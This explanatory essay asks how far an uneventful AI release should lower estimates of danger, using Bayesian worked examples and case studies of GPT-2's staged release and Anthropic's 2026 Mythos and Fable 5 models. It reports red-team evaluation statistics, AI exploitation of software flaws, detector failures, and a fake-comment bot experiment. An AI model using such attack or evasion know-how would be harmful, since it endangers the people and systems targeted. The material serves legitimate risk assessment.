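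If supporters of this defence accept results as evidence against a developer's private estimates, it is too strong to say that the defence cannot be refuted, because a long run of harmless releases without safeguards would damage the developer's credibility. The complaint is still fair when a company never publishes its estimates and releases the models it has called dangerous only with safeguards. Outsiders could not check that company's reasoning, and the safeguards might explain every uneventful release.

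## How far a quiet release should lower the estimate of danger

If harm after a release would raise people's estimate of a model's danger, the absence of harm must lower it, at least slightly. Econlib quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for this. A person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after seeing harm and after seeing none, weighted by how likely each result is. If one of those is above the present estimate, the other must be below it. An uneventful year is therefore some evidence of safety, though it may be very little. Two probabilities are enough to calculate how much.

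### The same quiet year, twice

Suppose people estimate before a release that there is a 30% chance the model is dangerous. Suppose also that the chance of a visible incident within a year is 2% if the model is safe and 40% if it is dangerous.

Among 1,000 releases like this, about 300 of the models would be dangerous, and 180 of those would get through the year without an incident. The other 700 would be safe, and 686 of them would have a quiet year. Dangerous models would therefore account for 180 of the 866 quiet years, or 21%, so a quiet year should lower the estimate of danger from 30% to about 21%.

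Now suppose that a dangerous model has a 95% chance of a visible incident. Only 15 of the 300 dangerous models would have a quiet year, alongside the same 686 safe ones, so about 2% of the 701 quiet models would be dangerous. A quiet year is strong evidence of safety in this case, although it was weak evidence in the previous one.

*Bayes' rule*, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gets the same answers by multiplying odds:

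odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under its rival. The odds that the model is safe start at 70 to 30, and a safe model has a 98% chance of a quiet year. If a dangerous model has a 40% chance of an incident, it has a 60% chance of a quiet year. The ratio is then 98 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives about 114 to 30. If a dangerous model has a 95% chance of an incident, the ratio is 98 ÷ 5, or nearly 20.

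The rule for when to withhold a model uses the chance of harm, which differs from the chance that the model is dangerous. If the next year is like the last, its chance of an incident falls from 13% to 10% in the first example and from 30% to 4% in the second.

The starting estimate matters too. Someone who began 90% sure that the model was dangerous would still be 85% sure after the weaker kind of quiet year, but only 31% sure after the stronger kind. Someone who began at 2% would end at about 1% after the weaker kind, so the two would still disagree even though both had reasoned correctly. Starting from a supposedly neutral estimate does not avoid the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about possible events that have not yet happened, points out that different neutral starting points can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends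 using any real information available.

### What decides the ratio

In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihood ratios to examine the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence." His main example was fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, animals intermediate between them once existed, and finding a fossil of one would strongly support the shared ancestry. Failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. If nobody has dug, the lack of a fossil is no evidence either way.

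For a released model, the equivalent question is how many visible incidents a dangerous model would have caused by now. Suppose it would cause an average of three in a year of wide use, with no safeguards and with people watching closely. If incidents happen independently, the chance of seeing none is 5%, as in the second example. Each later row of the table changes one of these circumstances and keeps the rest the same.

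| Circumstance | Visible incidents expected from a dangerous model | Chance of seeing none | 30% estimate falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of wide, unguarded, closely watched use | 3 | 5% | 2% |
| Two months of use instead of twelve | 0.5 | 61% | 21% |
| Observers notice and trace one incident in ten | 0.3 | 74% | 24% |
| Safeguards stop 19 incidents in 20 | 0.15 | 86% | 27% |
| The feared harm is one disaster every 20 years on average | 0.05 | 95% | 29% |

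**How long and how widely people used it.** *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures after a release as the table does, by multiplying the failure rate per use by the number of uses. It presents this as a first approximation that leaves out adaptive and adversarial behaviour, which is what a warning about misuse concerns. The number to count is therefore attempts at misuse, because ordinary uses such as asking for recipes don't test whether criminals can use the model. Attackers may also need months to learn what a model is good for, and if so, the first quiet months are weaker evidence of safety than later ones.

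Even the number of failed attempts can mislead, because what it shows depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass several stages to complete a dangerous task. Suppose testers try each of four stages ten times and the agent always fails. They want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support that conclusion for 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only ten. Hackers who break into a network can often keep their progress, like a burglar who can return the next night to the door where he left off. The calculation also assumes that the agent does no better in real use than in the test, which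 the test cannot check.

**Whether anyone would notice the harm and trace it to the model.** *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that some failures of AI systems stay hidden unless people set up the whole deployment to detect them. It proposes planting known faults in realistic work to see whether the surrounding system catches them. The same method could provide a number for the third row of the table. If investigators secretly posted 100 machine-written reviews and the website's staff found ten, the investigators would have some idea how much weight to give the staff's report of seeing no others.

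Tracing can also go wrong in the other direction. If the public blames AI for every large fraud, a safe model may have a 30% chance of an "incident" within the year. In the first worked example, a quiet year would then lower the estimate only to 27%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point about *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harm. A method's value as evidence depends on how much more often it finds harm in a dangerous model than in an acceptable one. If it finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the second figure is 85%, five failed attempts in a row multiply those odds by less than eight.

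**A quiet release is weaker evidence if safeguards kept the feared ability from the public.** When filters block nearly every dangerous request, a quiet year is good evidence about the product people used but poor evidence about the unguarded model in the warning. Calm after Fable 5 could therefore show less than calm after the full GPT-2. An observer who can find out how often the filters fail can still learn something about the unguarded model. In the table, if filters stopped only half of the incidents, 1.5 would still be expected, and a quiet year would lower the estimate to about 9%.

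The effects of these circumstances multiply. If a model were used for two months behind filters that stop 19 incidents in 20, and observers noticed one in ten of the rest, the expected number of visible incidents would be 0.0025, and the estimate of danger would barely fall from 30%.

How far a quiet release should lower the estimate of danger depends most on whether the warning was about many small harms or one large one. Watching more carefully can't make up for this difference.

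### Frequent harms and rare disasters

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates the chance that a harmful model will produce nothing harmful in a test of 520 prompts. The chance is 0.5% if the model does harm once in 100 prompts, 59% if it does harm once in 1,000, and 95% if it does harm once in 10,000.

For frequent harms, a clean record can be stronger evidence than an incident. Kaur compares a model that does harm in 1% of prompts with one that does so in 0.5%. In 520 prompts, the first should produce about five harmful answers and the second between two and three. If testers find exactly one, the result favours the safer hypothesis by nearly seven to one, because one is far fewer than the first model should produce. Similarly, a few cases of machine-written spam would show that someone had tried it, but they would count against a warning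 that spammers will flood the internet.

A quiet release should lower the estimate much less if the feared disaster is rare. Suppose a dangerous model would cause one disaster every 20 years on average and a safe one would never cause any. Someone who starts out thinking the model is 30% likely to be dangerous would need about 42 quiet years to lower that to 5%. No AI model has been in use for anything like that long, and people will probably replace this one within two or three years.

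The greater the harm a warning describes, the more evidence it takes to dismiss it. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Before concluding that the rate of harm is 0.5% rather than 1%, that regulator needs 915 independent prompts without harm. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 in favour of half that rate takes about 92,000. Each quiet month is therefore the weakest evidence against warnings of catastrophe, even though they require the most evidence to dismiss.

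At that point, the estimate has to rest on other evidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that safety engineers distinguish losses from *hazards*, conditions that can lead to a loss but have not yet done so. A quiet release shows an absence of losses, but a model that can write working attacks on hospital software is a hazard from the day someone publishes it, and testers can confirm that ability directly. Kaur notes that one harmful output that testers can reproduce proves the model is capable of it, while a clean record on a rare harm is almost no evidence that the model is incapable of causing it.

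### The rule of three

If nothing has gone wrong in n independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the risk per trial is about 3/n. This is because an event with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring, and setting that chance equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and gave it for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

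The rule requires a lot of evidence when the harm is rare, as with deaths caused by self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate.

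Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025. It counts 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.90 for human drivers in the same areas, so over that distance its cars had about 120 where people would have had more than 600. That is ample evidence about ordinary injuries, and *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, likewise found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The record does not settle whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and even if nobody had died, a fleet with RAND's benchmark death rate would have had about a 16% chance of driving that far without a death.

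The "95%" in the rule means that if the risk were above 3/n, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5% chance. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on a starting estimate of the risk. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people use both to make decisions.

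The figure 3/n is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Suppose a developer treats each of its releases as one trial and has had ten without harm. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%, and after only one quiet release the limit would be 95%. A developer that tried to be cautious by using these limits in its rule for withholding could justify withholding almost any model. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen to be conservative may backfire in this way when used to make decisions.

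### Trials that are not alike

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are similar and independent, and AI releases are neither.

Within one release, 1,000 similar requests from a single user count as fewer than 1,000 independent trials. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within a family are even mildly correlated (a correlation of 0.1), 520 prompts count as only about 150 independent ones. A week-long attack in which an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer counts as one trial.

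*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a cautious assessor who suspects that tests may resemble one another. If the assessor rules out the possibility that the software is perfect, a long enough run of successes can even *reduce* the assessor's confidence, because it starts to look as if every test is repeating the same easy case. This does not happen if the assessor gives the software some chance of having no faults at all, as one might with a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, but nobody thinks a large language model has that chance.

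The count must also start at the release. Anyone who restarts it after each incident will eventually find a long quiet stretch in the record of even a dangerous model. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a developer that does find failures, repairs them and keeps testing. They estimate the chance that the next output will contain a failure unlike any the testers have seen, and their limit on that chance remains valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop. They caution that even watching real use for a very long time may not reveal every kind of failure.

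One quiet release is hard to use as evidence about the next, because each model is stronger than the last. An engineer who sees a hundred cars cross a bridge safely learns little about whether it will hold a tank. Similarly, the quiet release of a model that could write a passable page of text is little evidence about the danger of one that can break into computers. Engineers do sometimes carry a safety record over to a changed system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for arguing from safe operation before a change to safety after it, but these methods assume that the change was an improvement.

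*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new area, where difficult situations make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. With 200 clean runs in the new area and no earlier record, a cautious assessor could be 84% confident in the car. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old area raised this only to 90%, and more would have added almost nothing, because the assessor's other assumptions limited how confident the assessor could be. The car was moving to easier conditions, whereas a developer that goes from a weak model to a strong one, or from a filtered product to an unfiltered one, is moving to harder ones and would need some other argument for counting its earlier quiet releases at all.

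### Tests that could have gone the other way

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without using prior probabilities. In her account, a test supports a claim only if, were the claim false, the test would probably have shown that. She calls this *severe testing*. Mayo (2025) explains in *Severe Testing* that failing to find an effect is evidence that there is none when the test had a high chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter.

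By that standard, an uneventful release is a severe test of the claim "this model is safe" if a dangerous model would have had a 95% chance of causing a visible incident. It is not a severe test if the chance was 40%, because 60% of dangerous models would also have caused no visible incident. The same standard applies to the claim that a precaution prevented a disaster.

Severity does not provide the probability of harm that a developer needs when deciding whether to withhold a model, so it cannot replace Bayes' rule here. But Mayo's objection to some uses of likelihood ratios applies to the worked example. A ratio compares two hypotheses, and the better one may still be poor. In her example, someone sees one white swan and takes it as strong evidence that 90% of swans are white, because it refutes the rival claim that all swans are black. But the sighting does not rule out 30% or 60%. Similarly,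 a critic can compare "the model is safe" with "the model is almost certain to cause an incident this year" and get a ratio of nearly 20 from a quiet year. If the alternative is instead a danger with a 10% chance of becoming apparent in a year, the ratio is 1.1.

Mayo directs this at a particular kind of statistical test, not at Bayesian reasoning in general, which can include any number of hypotheses. Suppose the original 30% is split equally among three kinds of danger, with a 95%, a 40% and a 10% chance of a visible incident in a year.

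| Kind of model | Estimate before | Estimate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (2% chance of an incident) | 70% | 81.6% |
| Dangerous, 95% chance | 10% | 0.6% |
| Dangerous, 40% chance | 10% | 7.1% |
| Dangerous, 10% chance | 10% | 10.7% |

After a quiet year, the total estimate of danger falls from 30% to about 18%. The estimate for the most conspicuous kind falls almost to zero, but the estimate for the kind that seldom shows itself rises slightly, because a quiet year is what that kind would usually produce. That year shows that a prediction of a flood of spam within months was wrong, but it gives someone who warned of one catastrophic attack in a decade little reason to worry less.

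## What the staged release of GPT-2 measured and what happened later

The harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 would have been frequent and visible, so an uneventful year should have been fairly strong evidence against its warning. How strong depends on whether anyone could have seen any misuse, and on what else people could download at the time.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages. In February 2019 it reported that getting a good passage from the model took a few tries. About half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI still feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked posts, and generate spam and phishing messages.

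Three of OpenAI's policy staff explained the decision the same day in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Jack Clark compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass. He said most manufacturers would not open their press campaign with the leak, but OpenAI had done so to see whether it would lead to a better public discussion. The comparison suggests a minor harm, but Clark later recalled that some of the implications OpenAI described were "quite dire". Miles Brundage added that other laboratories had withheld models before. He said the new part was doing so openly, because of possible misuse, and trying to make that a norm.

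### Four sizes in nine months

In February, OpenAI had no public plan for further releases. It announced the staged release in May, together with the second version. Before publishing that version, it considered how easily people could use each size of the model, how much work they would still have to do themselves, how soon others would build the same model, and how much demand there was to use it for good purposes. It said it was still uncertain about some of these.

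| Parameters | Published in 2019 | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | The full model could write product reviews to order |
| 355 million | May | This size was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and many others could already build one like it |
| 774 million | August | Readers found GPT-2's news articles almost as credible as real ones, and more than five groups had replicated the model |
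| 1.5 billion | November | The full model was only slightly more convincing than the previous size, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

In May OpenAI also gave the two largest versions to selected partners and published about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's writing for each model size and setting, so researchers without the full model could at least practise detecting its text. This partly answers Cohen's complaint that withholding the model hindered work on countermeasures.

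### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. According to OpenAI's August announcement, 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person generated the samples and chose which to show, as a propagandist would. The experiment therefore tested a person working with GPT-2, and provides less evidence about a program that posts whatever the model writes.

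For the final release, the Cornell team had people score the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI wrote that this small gain made it more inclined to publish the full model. Its announcement gave neither the number of readers nor a margin of error, so the last increase in size may have made no real difference to readers.

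The scores are a reasonable measure of what the full model would add once the 774-million-parameter version was public, but they don't show that publishing the earlier version had been safe. A developer that only checks what each release adds to the last could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one without finding any single step too large. The scores also leave out how many bad passages a user must discard to get a good one, which would matter a lot to someone who wants thousands of fake articles.

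The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism studied a more specific danger, extremist propaganda. Its researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) to write from white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist positions. They showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each. Software was poor at identifying this text, though the software could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

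OpenAI's own detector did better on ordinary GPT-2 output, catching about 95% of the full model's text, but that was still too low to rely on. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote one in 100 posts on a website. Among 10,000 posts, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 GPT-2 posts and 495 human posts, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be from GPT-2. If it were 99.9% accurate on both kinds of text, that share would be 91%. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful. It also acknowledged that publishing its detector would help people evade it.

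These results mostly supported OpenAI's capability claim. People believed the text, extremists could adapt the model, and software could not reliably detect the output. In August OpenAI wrote that such research made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement. It also said that either malicious use or a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full model. Middlebury then reported that extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda. OpenAI, which had never said how bad a finding would have to be to stop the release, went ahead with it.

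### What "no strong evidence of misuse" covered

OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which counted against the forecast of harm. It had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. It thought misuse would become more likely if such models grew more reliable and coherent. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that determined groups could build their own models without waiting for a release.

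OpenAI made this statement in the announcement that released the full model. It covers nine months of public access to the smallest version and less than three months of access to the 774-million-parameter version, but none to the full GPT-2. The statement can't show that the November release was quiet, because OpenAI made it before that release could have had any effect.

OpenAI could monitor public discussion and ask its partners what they had seen, but it couldn't observe people who ran a downloaded copy on their own computers. A spammer has little reason to publish the method, so the only trace might be the spam itself, which recipients would probably assume a person had written.

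An experiment in the last days before the full release showed how easily this could happen. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on earlier public comments and built a program to submit its output. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, the program posted 1,001 comments to a US government website about a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people with low incomes. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments submitted. Weiss then withdrew them and asked 108 people, who had first practised on easier examples, to tell machine-written comments from human ones. They classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.6% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

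This is very close to the astroturfing Zelikman had feared. It required only the version OpenAI had published in February, so withholding the larger versions could not have prevented it. The experiment also weakens the evidence from OpenAI's monitoring, because someone with worse intentions could have done the same thing on another website without announcing it.

It doesn't show that anybody used GPT-2 to flood a government website with comments. People who wanted to do that already had a cheap way. In the net neutrality campaign that Zelikman used as an example, programs that swapped words in and out of a template wrote more than 21 million of the 22 million comments. Comments from GPT-2 would have been harder to trace, but that matters only to someone who expects to be investigated.

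### Copies and larger models

The groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August mostly limited what they released. The company Hugging Face decided not to release the large model. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington kept the largest versions of Grover, a similar system, private. The start-up AI21 Labs published its text generator only in a size that matched what was already public. This is good evidence that OpenAI's decision influenced other developers, whether or not it reduced spam.

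A student used free computing from Google to train a full-size copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it on 1 July. After talking with OpenAI and others, the student held it back, still doubtful about OpenAI's decision but persuaded that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns. The copy produced worse text than even the smallest GPT-2, so withholding it protected nobody. A copy with the same number of parameters as the original may be much weaker, so the number of copies alone is hard to interpret.

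In August a team at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* that delaying a release for security works only if the model is difficult for others to replicate. To train the copy, they had to rebuild the collection of web pages that OpenAI had kept private. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the rebuilt collection nearly 500,000 times a month.

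Also in August, Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field an example of a complete staged release, and by then it was defending the delay more as practice than as a way to prevent harm.

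The November release is therefore a poor test. If a spammer could get a comparable model in August, little should have changed in November, whether or not such models were dangerous. August is the better starting point, and OpenAI's monitoring covers the first months after it. But a few months in which so little of the activity was visible justify only a modest reduction in the estimated danger.

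### Clark's verdict five years later

Clark thinks OpenAI was right about what people would do with language models but wrong about how soon they would do it and how much it would matter. In *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, he wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". The effects had also been less significant than he expected, and "the internet still has integrity". The most disruptive use so far had been producing poor-quality content to make money, which OpenAI did not list.

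His explanation is that OpenAI had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, when few groups, even among intelligence agencies, have that much skill and money. He says abuse became common only when companies put good models behind interfaces that anyone could use. The models probably had to become better as well as easier to use, because the published versions of GPT-2 were already easy to use in 2019. In May of that year, the programmer Adam King launched a website where anyone could try them by typing into a box, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse that November.

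Clark also thinks that OpenAI did too few experiments to support its list. He found its comparison of synthetic and real news articles helpful, but OpenAI had also warned about impersonation without testing it. This is a fair criticism, since Weiss tested something similar to the warning about faked posts in a few days, using only the smallest model. More experiments would have made the capability claim more convincing, but OpenAI would have learned much less from them about how many people wanted to post fake comments, which is where the forecast went wrong.

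Clark suspects that by withholding GPT-2, OpenAI encouraged others to build and publish similar models, including OpenGPT-2, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL, because they wanted to prove it wrong. The title of the Brown team's article fits this suspicion. But the number of copies is a bad measure of the danger, because fewer people would have bothered to copy the full model if OpenAI had let everyone download it in February. Withholding backfired only if it led someone to build a more capable model, or publish one sooner, than anyone otherwise would have, and Clark offers no evidence that it did.

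His cost figures are better evidence that delay could not achieve much for long. Like Howard, he puts the training cost at about $50,000 in 2019, and he calculates that the same job cost about $250 by 2024. If the price fell at a steady rate, it fell by a little more than half during the nine months of the staged release, to about $23,000. At that price, some people who could not afford to train a copy in February would have been able to.

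### Later evidence of misuse

OpenAI could observe misuse of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, much more closely. From June 2020 it let developers use GPT-3 through its own servers, where it could see their requests. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation but found a much wider range of abuse, including advertisements for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

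OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke OpenAI's rules. The company came to suspect that short posts that amplify misleading material or draw attention to it might be the greater danger. This casts some doubt on the 2019 research, since much of it had tested whether readers believed whole news articles.

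OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in 2019, but by March 2022 it had found hundreds of cases. GPT-3 was a better model than GPT-2, and it ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could see what people did with it. If GPT-2 had run there too, OpenAI might also have found misuse in 2019. The comparison therefore supports Clark's view that stronger models attracted more abuse, but it does not show how much of the increase came from better monitoring.

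It also shows how hard it is to judge whether the original warning was right. The 2019 list included spam, so medical spam could count as a successful prediction. But OpenAI presented it as an example of something that had not featured prominently in its early risk assessments. When a list of possible misuses doesn't indicate which will be common, people can keep counting new cases as successes for years.

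Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that by April 2025 OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This change fits Clark's judgement that the effects had been milder than feared, but it was a policy decision, not a measurement of how much propaganda people were producing. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in having fewer risks to clear before a release.

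Clark gave no figures for the severity of the misuse either, and he was writing in 2024. Models have improved enormously since then, so his verdict doesn't tell us how much damage AI-written spam, phishing and influence campaigns are doing in 2026. Estimating that damage would require counts of such messages over several years, a measure of the losses they cause, and an estimate of how much would have happened anyway with older methods. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI suggested that governments monitor the spread of AI and its effects on society. Clark had forgotten that the announcement included this proposal, which is the only part he still fully supports.

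### Whether a late success counts

The warning covered "large language models" as well as GPT-2, so later misuse of other models confirms part of it. But that misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI or its critics were right. According to Nolan, many critics had argued that OpenAI was exaggerating how much GPT-2 itself increased the risk of misuse. A critic could believe that and also expect spammers to use text generators eventually.

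The critics have been closer to right than OpenAI on the point that did divide them. OpenAI's announcement was hedged, so it is hard to call false, but Clark, who helped write it, admits that "what we saw as imminent and significant" turned out to be further away and, so far, less significant. Even Brundage, who still defends the decision given what OpenAI knew at the time, conceded in 2025 that, in hindsight, an immediate release would probably have been fine.

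Clark's 2019 forecast looks better than his later verdict suggests. He had predicted that the technology would become useful for disinformation within one or two years. GPT-3 became available 16 months after the GPT-2 announcement, and OpenAI thought its potential for disinformation dangerous enough to build its first defences around political content. Clark was roughly right about the pace of the technology, but the harm depended on what people chose to do with it, which he was much less successful at predicting.

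OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later explained the company's caution differently, attributing it to an old belief that AI would become powerful in one sudden jump, which would leave developers only weak systems to practise on. If so, the decision was practice, and whether GPT-2 was dangerous hardly matters. Brundage replied that none of the reasoning had depended on that belief. His interview from the day of the announcement supports him, at least about his own views. In it, he criticised people who assumed that AI would not matter "until it suddenly is a huge deal", and said the evidence increasingly pointed to more gradual change.

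Brundage worried more that OpenAI's new account would make future concerns look alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* likewise warns against concluding that OpenAI "looked silly" without understanding why its decision was a mistake. The 2019 research narrows down the reasons. Readers found GPT-2's text convincing, so the mistake was not about the quality of the writing and was more likely about demand. People who wanted to deceive others already had cheap methods, and few of them had the skill or patience to get good results from GPT-2. Neither obstacle would do much to prevent misuse of a model that works far better than the older methods and needs only a typed request.

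## Whether the 2026 release of Mythos-class models was quiet, and whether it tested the warning

OpenAI misjudged how many people would want to misuse GPT-2. Anthropic was less likely to make that mistake with Claude Mythos Preview, because criminals and governments were already breaking into computers for money and secrets and would want a better tool. In 2026 people argued instead about whether the model was that much better, and whether Anthropic disproved its own warning by releasing Fable 5 two months later.

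### What Anthropic warned of in April

On 7 April, Anthropic claimed that AI could outdo nearly all humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set out the company's evidence the same day. The researchers ran several Claude models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. At the top level, the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level on ten programs that already had all their security updates. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it to find a serious flaw overnight, and in the morning they had a working attack.

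Outsiders couldn't check most of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the unpublished reports. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can compute its code again and confirm that the report existed in April. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw.

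The forecast of harm came with no such check. The warning that the fallout "could be severe" included no number or date, and it concerned what would happen once such abilities spread, not Anthropic's own release. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might gain more at first if the leading companies released such models carelessly. They also thought the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". These claims are reasonable, but hardly any outcome could contradict them, because a calm year would suggest that the companies had been careful and a bad year would fit the predicted tumult.

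Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It would release later models of the same class more widely only after safeguards were in place. It would try new safeguards first on an Opus model, which could do less damage if the safeguards failed.

### Outside tests of the capability claim

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps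 per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Most real networks would be harder to attack. Nobody was defending the test range, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had given it initial access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

Mythos Preview at first failed on a second range, which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, explains that some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of the model. Later, the version Anthropic gave its partners completed the second range in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

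Epoch AI considered finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI called this a major advance.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, who had already searched their code with several other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found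 flaws better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, so there may have been few flaws left to find. Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws has held up well. The model can also find flaws, as Anthropic claimed, but the improvement over earlier models may be smaller than the April announcement suggested.

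### A release one week after a warning

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter is triggered, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad, and reported that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview, got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters.

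The dates are awkward for Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position on Mythos-class models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | It must make progress on safeguards before a wide release |
| 22 May | No company, including Anthropic, has strong enough safeguards |
| 2 June | Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers have yet to develop them |
| 9 June | Its safeguards are "now robust enough for a general release" |
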